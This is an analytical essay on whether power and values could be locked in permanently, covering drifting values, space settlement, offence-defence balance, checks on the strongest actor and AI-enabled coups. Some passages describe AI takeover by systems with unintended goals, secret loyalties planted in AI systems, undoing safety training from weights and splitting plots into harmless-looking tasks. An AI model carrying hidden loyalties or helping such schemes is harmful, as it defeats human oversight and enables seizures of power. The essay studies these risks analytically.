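Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that an institution could pursue almost any values for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and let it defend itself. They mainly discuss whether a dominant party could keep its position, so their argument doesn't show that anyone is likely to gain it.

A permanent institution would also depend on alignment, meaning success in building AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intended. Nobody yet knows how to align AGI reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution would need to solve only a fairly easy version of the problem. Aligning AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and an institution without rivals could use slow, expensive methods. Small mistakes about its founders' values might not matter much either. If developers build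 AGI without solving alignment, they think the most likely result is that AI systems with unintended goals take control, so people could escape a permanent human tyrant and still not be free.

They consider the claims about storing information and defending a dominant institution solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift because they can't rule out every source of change. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, since it could stop developing. To last for trillions of years, it would have to leave Earth and avoid being disrupted by aliens or unexpected physical events. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that this is possible, and they say its feasibility deserves a probability of at least 20 per cent.

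Such a society could be feasible and still never be built. If there were a 20 per cent chance that it was feasible, and a 10 per cent chance that someone would build it if they could, the overall chance would be 2 per cent. More broadly, MacAskill expects events before 2100 to settle about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

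### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. In Forethought's essay on lock-in, MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can secure their power for ten years. They use that time to secure it for another 20 years, then 40, and so on. After 17 steps they would have ruled for over a million years. He calls the point at which this becomes possible "lock-in escape velocity".

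To see what the leaders would have to achieve, consider an invented example in which a regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in the first period. The table gives its chance of survival depending on how that risk then changes.

| Risk of falling in each period | Lasts 10 periods | Lasts 1,000 periods | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| Falls slowly: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 74% | 47% | 0% |
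| Halves each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Halves each time but never goes below 0.1% | 81% | 30% | 0% |

The regime whose risk keeps halving has an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever, because its later risks add up to very little. In the second row, the risk also shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the regime is certain to fall eventually. The last row could represent a regime that had solved every problem except some rare danger it couldn't remove.

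Opponents would need to act early. If the regime's risk of falling halves each period, nearly nine-tenths of the total risk comes in the first three. During that time, the regime might still look like an ordinary government with a decade or two left.

MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may already have reached escape velocity. Their liberal ideas have survived in modified form for around 250 years, and could become permanent if the United States won a race to superintelligence and AI systems then enforced them. But the original constitution also protected slavery, and a more effective way of preserving the founders' values might have made slavery permanent.

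### Hanson's doubts about permanent values

Hanson doubts that immortality would have these effects. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely but often change their values. Computer software doesn't die either, yet people keep changing what it does, and it gradually "rots", becoming less useful or harder to maintain. He also sees many reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind, where learning couldn't affect them.

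These examples show that living forever isn't enough to keep values stable. They are less of a problem for Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, whose proposal relies on resets and supervision in case values drift. A city, by contrast, can't bring back its founders to overrule the present council. But resetting systems and forbidding new ideas would make an institution slow to adapt, which it could survive only if it had no serious competitors.

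Hanson thinks competitors are likely. He writes that it is easy to imagine many immortal beings competing with one another, and that biologists long believed individual bacteria were immortal. He doubts that one AI system could improve fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind, and he argues that MacAskill doesn't show how a slower process could lead to the same result.

He had earlier made a related criticism of Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and had argued that digital people might create societies that stayed stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky (2021) acknowledged that this argument was one of the less developed parts of his case. He thought technology could largely end instability caused by ageing, natural disasters or a government's inability to monitor its people, but accepted that competition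 between societies might still cause it, because governments of digital people could attack or threaten one another.

Karnofsky gave several reasons why competition might end anyway. Whoever first automated scientific research might make several centuries' progress in a few months. The major powers might instead divide up the galaxy by agreement, or find that settlements in space were easier to defend than to attack. He also thought continued competition might have a predictable result. In the future he took Hanson to be describing, the population would grow until nearly everyone had to work constantly to survive. Rulers would rise and fall, but how most people lived might never change. This is very close to what Assadi calls an evolutionary future.

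Karnofsky's reply weakens Hanson's criticism but doesn't defeat it. He shows how competition could end but not that it probably will, and he says he is far from confident. His stronger argument, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also make, is that a society open to change keeps getting new chances to become permanently closed.

Hanson's main worry about MacAskill's proposals is that a central power strong enough to limit competition and give people time to reflect on their values might itself become permanent. Competition might also make values converge eventually, but he expects convergence to happen much faster under a central regulator.

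Hanson adds that even a ruler who dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise permanent institution, though they say that, according to the best models, the first sighting of another civilisation is billions of years away. The aliens might be no better than the ruler they challenged, and a billion years is more than four million times as long as a typical ancient empire lasted.

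### Institutions that no longer need people

Humans could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems could do more of this work better or more cheaply than people, institutions would have less reason to serve them.

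People could lose their influence without any AI system planning a takeover. Companies that kept human managers might lose business to those that replaced them with AI, and governments that kept human officials might fall behind their rivals. As AI systems produced more of the wealth, the companies that owned them could spend more on influencing politics and culture, and could use that influence to weaken the rules protecting human jobs. People might still vote while AI systems wrote most of the news and carried out most of the elected politicians' decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe.

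Such a future would remove the protection that rebellion has given people. A general strike, for example, is useless if nobody needs the strikers' work. But it would not make any ruler secure. Leading companies and governments might continue to rise and fall, though humans would have no say in it.

Oil states are a partial comparison. Governments that get most of their money from oil depend less on taxing their citizens, and many have been able to refuse them political rights. But Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one. Good institutions can therefore survive when a government depends less on taxpayers, although Norway still needs its people to run the country and extract the oil.

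Pensioners may be a more hopeful example. They no longer work, but they have a lot of influence in many democracies because they own property and vote. People might likewise keep their influence by owning the AI systems and deciding what those systems may do. But most workers have elderly relatives and expect to retire one day, which gives them reasons to treat pensioners well that AI systems would not have.

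## Whether a balance among many powers could last

Pensioners keep their savings because courts and police would stop anyone who tried to take them. Independent powers have no courts or police above them, so each keeps what it owns only while the others can't seize it or don't think it worth the effort. If seizing things always took enough effort to deter everyone, the world might avoid both a single ruler and ruinous competition for a very long time. Small communities could ignore their competitors, as Assadi's Andaman Islanders did, without a world government.

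### Why defensive advantages have been temporary

The offence–defence balance is political scientists' term for how much effort attacking takes compared with defending. Under defence-dominance, holding territory or resources takes much less effort than seizing them. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is a standard work on the subject, and Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later asked how to measure the balance.

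A simple version of the measure is the number of pounds, *k*, that an attacker must spend to overcome each pound of defence. A community with a share *d* of the world's military spending is safe from a rival with a share *a* if *a* is less than *k* × *d*. If *k* is 3, a community with 10 per cent is safe from a rival with 25 per cent but not from one with 40 per cent. A community with only 2 per cent would need *k* to be above 30 to hold off a rival with 60 per cent, and above 49 to hold off everyone else together.

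The balance also affects how much states fear one another. Townsend (2020), writing about weapons in orbit, traces the term "security dilemma" to the scholar John Herz. A state that arms only to protect itself can alarm its neighbours, who arm in turn and leave it no safer. The problem is milder when defence is cheap and people can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. This is easier with city walls than with tanks, which can be used to attack as well as defend.

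MacAskill's essay for Forethought cites castles and trench warfare as defensive advantages that new weapons eventually overcame. In 1453 Ottoman cannon breached the land walls of Constantinople, which had kept out attackers for about 1,000 years. Engineers then built lower, thicker walls, and sieges became slow again. From late 1914 to early 1918 the front line in France and Belgium hardly moved, but in 1940 Germany used tanks and aircraft to defeat France in six weeks.

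These reversals all came from new inventions or new ways of using them, so they would stop at technological maturity. Whichever side had the advantage then would keep it, and history gives little reason to expect the defenders to have it.

### Safe from conquest and from correction

Strong defence would protect tyrants as well as free communities, and the safer a community is from outsiders, the less they can do for the people and animals inside it. The Vietnamese army could not have removed Pol Pot if defending Cambodia had been far easier than invading it. His subjects would have had to rely on escape or revolt.

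MacAskill adds that lasting defence-dominance would make the first distribution of resources extremely important. He applies this to star systems, which their owners might be able to hold indefinitely. If people claimed stars on a "finders keepers" basis, whoever was most powerful when settlement began could stay powerful for as long as the stars burned. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A more principled method could also go wrong if its principles were mistaken. Owners might later sell or give away some of their stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. Other animals and digital minds not yet created would own nothing at the start, so they could gain a share only if an owner gave them one.

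### A race between the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Robin Hanson (1998) worked out what might happen if nobody divided up space in advance. He imagines colonists who send out "seeds", craft that can land at an "oasis" such as a star, grow a colony there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive keeps it. Colonies want different things and act independently.

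An example with invented numbers shows which colonists would lead. Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light, and one in ten survives each 20 light years of flight. A colony that grows for longer before launching can send more seeds, so it can send them further and still expect one to survive.

| Years at each oasis | Seeds launched | Length of flight (light years) | Years from landing to landing | Average speed (share of light speed) |
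|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 90 | 22% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 60 | 220 | 27% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 80 | 360 | 22% |

Colonists who leave after 100 years pull ahead of the others, whatever their reasons. If they stayed another 50 years to enjoy themselves, their average speed would fall to 22 per cent of the speed of light, and after a million years they would be about 50,000 light years behind colonists who left after 100.

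In Hanson's model, the colonists at the frontier are those who maximize their average speed, *x*/*T*, where *x* is the length of a flight and *T* is the time from one landing to the next. They must also keep *N*/*A* at 1 or more, where *N* is the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* is the number needed for one to survive. If *N*/*A* were above 1, some colonists could use the spare seeds to fly further or leave sooner, and would overtake the rest. *N*/*A* therefore settles at exactly 1 at the frontier. In the example, each colony launches 1,000 seeds and loses 999 of them.

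This also determines who leaves first. The colony in the example grows a hundredfold between its 50th and 100th years but only tenfold in the next 100, so colonists who left at year 50 would miss the colony's fastest growth. Hanson shows that if the danger of flight is constant, frontier colonists wait until growth at home begins to slow. He suggests that people with the preferences this process selects would stay in our solar system until its economy slowed.

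Colonists at the frontier would then spend enormous resources on the journey. Making each seed twice as tough, so that it faces half the danger per light year, reduces the number needed to its square root. A million of these seeds would do as well as a trillion ordinary ones, and so would a thousand seeds that are four times as tough. Colonists would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on a seed that is twice as tough as on an ordinary one.

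Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier, but life there might be no more pleasant than at the frontier. Colonists who fell behind would keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the leaders instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. A slower wave of colonists with different preferences might later use what was left.

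The model leaves out agreements among colonies, collisions with another wave of settlers, and differences in how hard oases are to defend. Agreements could change the result completely. Hanson (2008) later wrote that how our descendants behave will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

### Reaching every galaxy from one star

Hanson's argument also requires many generations of colonists, because selection changes each generation only slightly. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe a way to settle the universe in two or three generations. Self-copying machines would take apart Mercury in about 31 years and turn its material into solar collectors around the sun. The collectors would power launchers that send probes directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would carry a machine that could copy itself from local materials, and the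 copies would settle the rest of the galaxy it reached.

The table gives their estimates of how long the collectors would have to run to launch all the probes. The main design has a 30-gram replicator, and the 500-ton replicator is a deliberately cautious upper limit.

| How a probe slows down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Energy for 30-gram replicators | Energy for 500-ton replicators |
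|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| Expansion of the universe, without a rocket | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

Nobody has built anything like a 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. If space contained ten times as many large dust particles, probes would have trouble getting beyond the small group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. But even 11,400 years is very short compared with journeys that could take billions of years.

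With so few generations, settlers' values would be less likely to drift. Suppose each generation had a 0.1 per cent chance of changing its aims. After two generations, 99.8 per cent of lineages would still have their original aims, but only about 19 per cent would after the roughly 1,700 generations needed to cross the Milky Way in hops of 60 light years. Settlers who valued music could also expand as fast as anyone else and take up music once there was nothing left to claim. Carrying the instruction to take up music later would add almost no weight, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that all of a replicator's data would fit into a few grams. Hanson's wildfire therefore seems likely only if settlers have to stop and grow at many stars along the way.

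### Why equal strength on Earth might not last in space

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that resources matter more than a head start when the distances are great. Over a billion light years, a probe that was faster by one part in a billion would make up for leaving a year later. If two groups start from the same place with mature technology and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send a slightly faster probe to every target and reach them all first.

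A small lead that grows as groups settle space is more worrying than a distribution of resources that stays fixed. A group with 51 per cent of the resources might get nearly all the stars, and its rival almost none, without a war. Two powers that had balanced each other for centuries on Earth would then no longer do so in space.

The weaker group might still win by launching secretly, before its rival expected a race. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely travel, and if both groups reached that limit, luck would decide who arrived first. The weaker group could also gather energy from nearby stars before heading further out. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group's probes take 240 years to fly straight to a target 200 light years away. The poorer group would need 361 years to go directly but only 214 if it collected resources first. The richer group could do the same,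 though, so this works only against a careless opponent. Equal powers that wanted to stay equal would do better to agree on shares before either left.

### The cost of attacking a star system

Such an agreement would last only if neither side could profit from attacking the other later. Sandberg assumes that nobody could, because defenders who were about to lose could destroy their resources and leave the invader worse off. That threat might deter an invader who wanted the resources, but it wouldn't deter one who feared the defenders or wanted them dead.

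The interview podcast 80,000 Hours considers this question for two civilisations, each using the energy of every star in its galaxy. If defenders have the advantage, violence won't be worthwhile and there should be little of it. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* argues that space warfare does seem mostly to favour defenders, though its author warns that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about particular points.

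Conquest looks difficult. A laser beam can't change course, so it could hit only targets whose movements the attacker had predicted, perhaps millions of years ahead. An invading fleet would have to slow down when it arrived. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion-powered craft travelling at 80 per cent of light speed would need to weigh about 450,000 kilograms at launch for every kilogram it landed, while the defenders could draw on a star and its planets. With antimatter rockets, the launch weight falls to about seven kilograms for every kilogram landed, so the defenders' advantage depends a lot on which rockets are possible.

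Destroying a settlement is much easier than capturing it, because a weapon doesn't have to slow down when it arrives. One kilogram moving at 99 per cent of light speed carries about as much energy as 130 million tons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Defenders might survive by spreading out among many moving habitats, but a community that wanted to live on a single planet would remain exposed. Defence-dominance in the usual sense, meaning that territory is easier to defend than to capture, wouldn't stop an attacker from killing the people who live there.

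Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in orbit today, even though they can study the actual weapons, so nobody should be very confident about which side would have it in a war between galaxies. *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024), in a journal of the US Air Force's Air University, argues that advances in weapons, mobility and tracking favour attackers. The Space Review's *The future of war in space is defensive* rejects the belief that offence is stronger.

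### Whether expansion would bring war

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in his book *Dark Skies* that expansion into space would raise the risk of war and despotism. In a Nautilus essay inspired by the book, Torres argues that colonising the universe could make human annihilation more likely even if there are no aliens. The essay draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory. Populations that live apart for long enough tend to become different, and groups with no authority above them have reasons to fear one another. If each group also had weapons that could destroy the others, a frightened one might strike first.

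*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, accepts that planners should take the risk of vast suffering seriously. But it calls Torres's "Hobbesian" picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that such arguments could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

The fear of war seems most justified early on, while people live on a few planets and moons around one star. Weapons could travel between settlements in months, and one hit might destroy a small settlement. Despotism would be a danger too. Boehm's foragers could walk away from a bully, but settlers on Mars would need machines for air, and whoever controlled the machines could kill anyone who disobeyed. War between galaxies makes less sense, because an attacker would have to aim at whatever might be there millions of years later. Even if distance eventually made people safer, they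 would first have to survive the period when they lived close together.

### Distance as a limit on control

Distance also makes it hard to rule an empire by sending orders. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the sun, and about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. Sandberg points out that nobody can enforce coordination over such distances, so bad rules, or none, could lead to enormous waste once settlers lose contact.

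Settlers could carry an enforcer with them, however. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group might fill the universe with "police probes" to stop anyone from escaping its control. The probes could remain in place indefinitely and interfere only when someone broke the rules. They would need no further orders, because they would all carry the same instructions from the start. Several powers could use the same method without a common ruler. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes treaties that AI systems on both sides would enforce, provided each side could verify that the other's systems were loyal to the treaty.

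Distance would then make the rules hard to correct. Suppose the founders discovered a serious mistake 100 years after launching probes at 99 per cent of light speed. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a radio message would take another 9,900 years to reach the probes. They might also have orders to ignore it, since an enforcer that accepted new instructions would be easier to hijack.

People fleeing such a system might escape if they left early enough. Armstrong and Sandberg note that fugitives could head for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that their rulers would learn which way they had gone too late for anyone to catch them. This would work only if police probes weren't already ahead of them.

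Under current theories, the expansion of the universe will carry clusters of galaxies so far apart in roughly 100 billion years that nothing can travel between them. No cluster could then conquer or aid another. According to *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a change in our understanding of physics or cosmology could alter such scenarios dramatically.

### Meeting other civilisations

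Aliens could upset any of these arrangements long before then. Assadi, crediting Lukas Finnveden, notes that the problem of competition returns every time civilisations from different planets meet. Humans might agree among themselves to settle space slowly and carefully, then find that faster aliens had already taken most of it. Armstrong and Sandberg think this fear could lead a civilisation to claim the universe first, even if it would rather leave it empty. If defenders had a strong advantage, though, humans could keep what they already held when the aliens arrived.

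### The facts that would decide the matter

How long a balance could last depends mainly on the resources needed to attack a defended star system and on whether founders can permanently set settlers' values before they leave.

| | Values stay fixed | Values drift |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack costs much more than defence** | Communities keep their first shares and their founders' values | Communities keep their first shares but change independently |
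| **Attack is cheap** | The strongest founders can spread their values by conquest | Conquest continues and favours whatever wins wars |

The speed of settlement affects both how much values drift and how many groups get a share. Fast, direct flights leave little time for values to drift, but they also let a slightly richer group take nearly everything before anyone else arrives. Slower settlement in short hops gives more groups a chance to claim territory and leaves more time for selection to change them.

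Engineers and astronomers can already study rockets and dust, but whether anyone can make settlers' values permanent depends on AI systems that don't exist yet. People may therefore have to agree on how to divide space before they know whether that is possible. The best hope for a lasting balance that stays open to improvement is probably a world where attacking others is hard and values can still change. Each community could then learn from its mistakes without being conquered, but outsiders couldn't rescue people living in a community that failed to learn.

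## Proposed checks on the strongest actor

Anyone strong enough to rescue people from every possible tyrant could also rule those people. A check on the strongest actor must be able to stop it, but may then become the new strongest actor.

A guardian can sometimes avoid both failures. Suppose it holds 35 per cent of the world's military power, and three states hold 30, 20 and 15 per cent. The guardian can defeat any one state, but the three states together could defeat the guardian, so nobody is dominant. This arrangement would fail if one state's share grew to half, because no guardian could then be stronger than that state. It would also fail if the guardian made a deal with the strongest state, or if the states quarrelled when they needed to act together, as Qin's neighbours did.

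### Madison's divided offices

The American statesman James Madison (1788) looked for a check that didn't need a guardian in *The Federalist 51*, his defense of the proposed US Constitution. He thought elections were the main control on a government but weren't enough, so he wanted to divide power among separate offices and give the people in each both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Officials wouldn't have to be virtuous, because even a senator who cared only about his own importance would have a reason to defend the Senate against the president.

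Madison therefore wanted the members of each branch to have little say over who served in the others or what they earned. He made an exception for appointing judges, because they need special qualifications and because he expected that permanent tenure would soon make them independent of whoever chose them. He also thought the legislature tends to dominate in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers. He doubted that an absolute presidential veto would be safe or sufficient, since a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis.

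A majority of citizens can also oppress a minority. An authority independent of the people, such as a hereditary king, might protect the minority, but Madison warned that it might equally take the majority's side or turn against everyone. He preferred a large country with so many interests and religions that an unjust majority would rarely form.

The Constitution he was defending left enslaved people out of this arrangement. It gave slave states extra seats in the House of Representatives by counting three-fifths of their enslaved people. Officials competed with one another, but none needed the votes of enslaved people. Other animals today also have no votes that officials need to win.

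Madison's method also assumes that officials are separate people who want different things, work at roughly the same speed and can't copy themselves. If the president, Congress and the courts all relied on copies of one AI adviser, the three branches might in effect want the same thing. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes a fictional scenario in which a council oversees all American AI development. A company called Apex AI holds only three of the nine seats, but supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Apex's systems gradually come to draft most of the proposals and determine what the other members read, so those members can still vote but no longer have an independent way to decide how.

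### A guardian with a single task

Some people hope an AI guardian could be more trustworthy than Madison's hereditary king. Its only task would be to stop anyone else from gaining too much power. It might act only when a company or state passed some limit, such as a fixed share of the world's computing power. Its designers would try to prevent abuse by training it to use as little force as possible.

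The limit would be hard to set. A guardian that broke up every large concentration of power would also break up an alliance formed to restrain it. If it made an exception for such alliances, anyone who wanted to rule the world could claim to be leading one. The guardian might also have bad aims from the start. The three states in the earlier example could still correct it, but a guardian that had to find every secret AI project and home-made weapon would probably need far more than 35 per cent of the world's power.

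Expiry dates on major new laws and institutions might help check the strongest actor. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by MacAskill, recommends that they lapse unless people renew them. It cites a letter to Madison in which Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, an international project to build the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

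But Intelsat couldn't have used its satellites to conquer a member that wanted to leave. A strong enough guardian could ignore its expiry date, so the date would be useful only if others controlled something the guardian needed.

### How AI could help someone seize power

People have resisted seizures of power partly by refusing to help. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Overthrowing a government also requires many people to cooperate, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. AI systems could do the work of people who might have refused.

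*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways someone could use AI to seize power. A head of state could make military AI systems loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone involved in developing AI could give systems a secret loyalty, which might persist as those systems helped to build their successors. Or a small group could have sole access to the best AI for planning, cyberwarfare or designing weapons. These routes could overlap, since a company with much better AI than anyone else might also find it easiest to hide such a loyalty.

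Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 army units, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that none refuses is about 1 per cent (0.8^20). If 20 copies of one AI system replace the units, they will probably all make the same decision. If the chance of refusal is still 20 per cent, the plotters would have an 80 per cent chance of getting all the help they need. Replacing people with AI could therefore make a coup much easier even if the AI was no more obedient than the people it replaced.

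### AI systems that refuse to help

Developers could restore some of this protection by training AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. This would be safer than an AI guardian because a system that only refuses requests can't easily make itself a ruler.

Making AI systems refuse reliably is an unsolved problem. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that users have often got AI systems to do things their developers had tried to prevent. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply undo some kinds of safety training. Refusal therefore restrains a company's customers much better than it restrains the company itself or a government that takes the weights. Plotters might also split their plan into tasks that each look harmless.

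Even a perfectly reliable AI system would need a rule for which requests to refuse. A rule against helping to remove any sitting government would have barred the Romanian army from turning against Ceaușescu in 1989. A rule that allowed help against bad governments would leave AI systems to decide which governments were bad. A narrower rule could forbid them to help cancel elections, ignore courts or hide military orders from the legislature. This would be easier to apply in a democracy, but it would do little for people without elections or independent courts.

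### Dividing control and inspecting it

Madison's method could apply to AI if different organisations controlled the models, the computers that run them and the armed forces. Each could withhold what it controlled if it saw another trying to take power, and none could do much alone. Forethought proposes parts of such a system, including military AI from several companies and oversight by several branches of government. It also suggests that other democracies should expand their role in making chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already control essential parts of the supply chain, and new factories take years to build, so these countries could have a lot of bargaining power while AI was improving quickly.

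The separate organisations would still be unequal, because an army can seize a data centre and not the other way round. Foreign chip makers would lose influence once the leading country had enough chips, or machines that could make more. Dividing control would also block some urgent decisions by mistake, even if nobody were plotting anything. If three organisations each wrongly blocked 5 per cent of these decisions independently, about 14 per cent would fail (1 − 0.95^3).

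In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar was sceptical of putting all AI development into one institution modelled on the Manhattan Project. She and MacAskill are more enthusiastic about a body like Intelsat, which would give contracts to several competing developers. This would preserve some competition under common rules, though the developers might have similar views about who should have power.

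Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties and check who was using the most capable systems and for what. They would need access but no military force, so they could do little harm if they were corrupt, but they would also have to rely on others to act on their findings. Secret loyalties might also be very hard to detect if the developer's AI was far more advanced than anything the auditors had.

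Hadshar thinks such audits are helpful but limited, and that blocking one group's route to power may make another group more likely to succeed. She currently leans towards measures that would help in many situations, such as giving the public AI tools for checking facts and making forecasts. She also wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists, not just the executive, to have access to the best AI. This seems right, because dividing power is useful only if the people in each office can tell when another office is abusing it.

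### Why those who stand to lose may not act

Nearly everyone, including most people who are powerful now, would lose if a few people gained control of the world. This is a strong reason to expect resistance, but Hadshar gives several reasons it might not be enough.

AI could improve faster than legislatures and courts can respond. People might not notice what was happening, because companies and governments would keep their best systems and private deals secret, and the start of permanent rule might look like an ordinary corruption scandal. A war, mass unemployment or a dispute over whether AI systems are conscious could also distract people. Plotters could buy off many of the present elite, since AI might make those elites richer than ever.

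Elections might continue. In one of Hadshar's examples, nobody has a job, and the parties choose candidates with help from biased AI systems. The candidates compete by offering larger payments from the state. Voters are happy to get richer, while a few people who control the leading AI companies decide foreign policy, investment and what most people read. Hadshar doesn't expect a country like the United States to take the vote away, and it might not need to if the people in power no longer cared much who won.

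These reasons show only that resistance could fail. Hadshar told Qureshi in December 2025 that if AI never advanced beyond its level then, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about extreme concentration. Her argument therefore depends heavily on AI replacing most human work. The history of alliances does support her more general point, because Napoleon's enemies knew who he was and what he was doing, yet more than a decade passed before all the major powers fought him together.

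### Threats of sabotage between states

States might restrain one another even if the safeguards inside each of them failed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because neither would survive. Under MAIM, no state would try to use AI to dominate the others because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, if these failed, bomb the project's data centres.

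The threat of sabotage has an important advantage over an ordinary alliance because a rival wouldn't need AI as good as the leader's, only the ability to break the leader's AI before it was finished. The fear of retaliation should also discourage false accusations, since a state that attacked a harmless project could expect an attack on its own.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford objects that AI lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective. Everyone would know if a nuclear missile had hit a city, but AI development has no equally clear line that a state must not cross, and rivals can see little of it. The victim of sabotage may not know who was responsible or be able to retaliate, and the sabotage may not delay a project for long.

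AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is for states to track one another's progress. Spies might count chips and power stations, but a better method of training AI on the same chips would change neither number.

Missing a forbidden project or attacking over a false alarm could be disastrous. Suppose a state secretly runs a forbidden project in 2 per cent of years, and its rival detects 80 per cent of these projects. In the other years, the rival has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly believing it has found one. About three-quarters of its alarms would then be false. If the rival attacked at every alarm, it would usually be attacking a state with no forbidden project, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late.

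Security creates another problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that AI projects would have to keep terrorists from stealing their systems while remaining open to surveillance and sabotage by rival states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

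Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. They think states will be tempted to sabotage one another whatever anyone recommends, so it is better to make the threat of sabotage stable. This is a good argument for agreeing on rules and warnings in advance. It doesn't show that the threat would prevent dominance, because a state may badly want to stop its rival but not know when to act.

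According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, any such plan needs a stage of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt, and interrupting it must prevent AI smarter than people. Barnett and Scher, who work at the same institute, would prefer to move from threats to an agreed "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let countries halt dangerous AI development together. They rate the risk of war as low under such an agreement and high under threats of sabotage, but the risk of locking in something bad as moderate in both cases. An international body able to stop everyone's AI development would need checks of its own, particularly if it could make exceptions for its strongest members.

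### Promises from a state that has pulled ahead

A state that nobody stopped from gaining an overwhelming advantage might still promise not to use it. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. This would be meant to avoid a preventive war, in which a rival attacks before the advantage arrives. They think it is far from clear that AI could give any country such an advantage, but rivals might act on the fear that it will.

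They set out the problem as a game, which is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a preventive war, and the rival would lose 100 if the United States overran it. The rival does better by attacking first if it thinks the chance of being overrun is above 20 per cent. An aggressive American government would gain 100 from overrunning the rival and a restrained one would gain nothing, but the rival can't tell which one it faces.

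Spending money now would not reliably show that the United States has good intentions, because an aggressive government would be willing to spend more than a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive government would pay up to 120 because it would also get to overrun its rival later.

A useful promise has to make aggression itself more expensive. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost.

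| Kind of cost | Example | Would it stop an aggressive government? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now, whatever happens | Spending money to show good intentions | No, because the money has already gone |
| Paid later, whatever happens | Years of upkeep on a foreign base | No, because it would pay either way |
| Paid only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation | Only if this cost more than 100 |
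| Paid now, but recovered if it keeps the promise | Property held by a third party | Only if the property was worth more than 100 |

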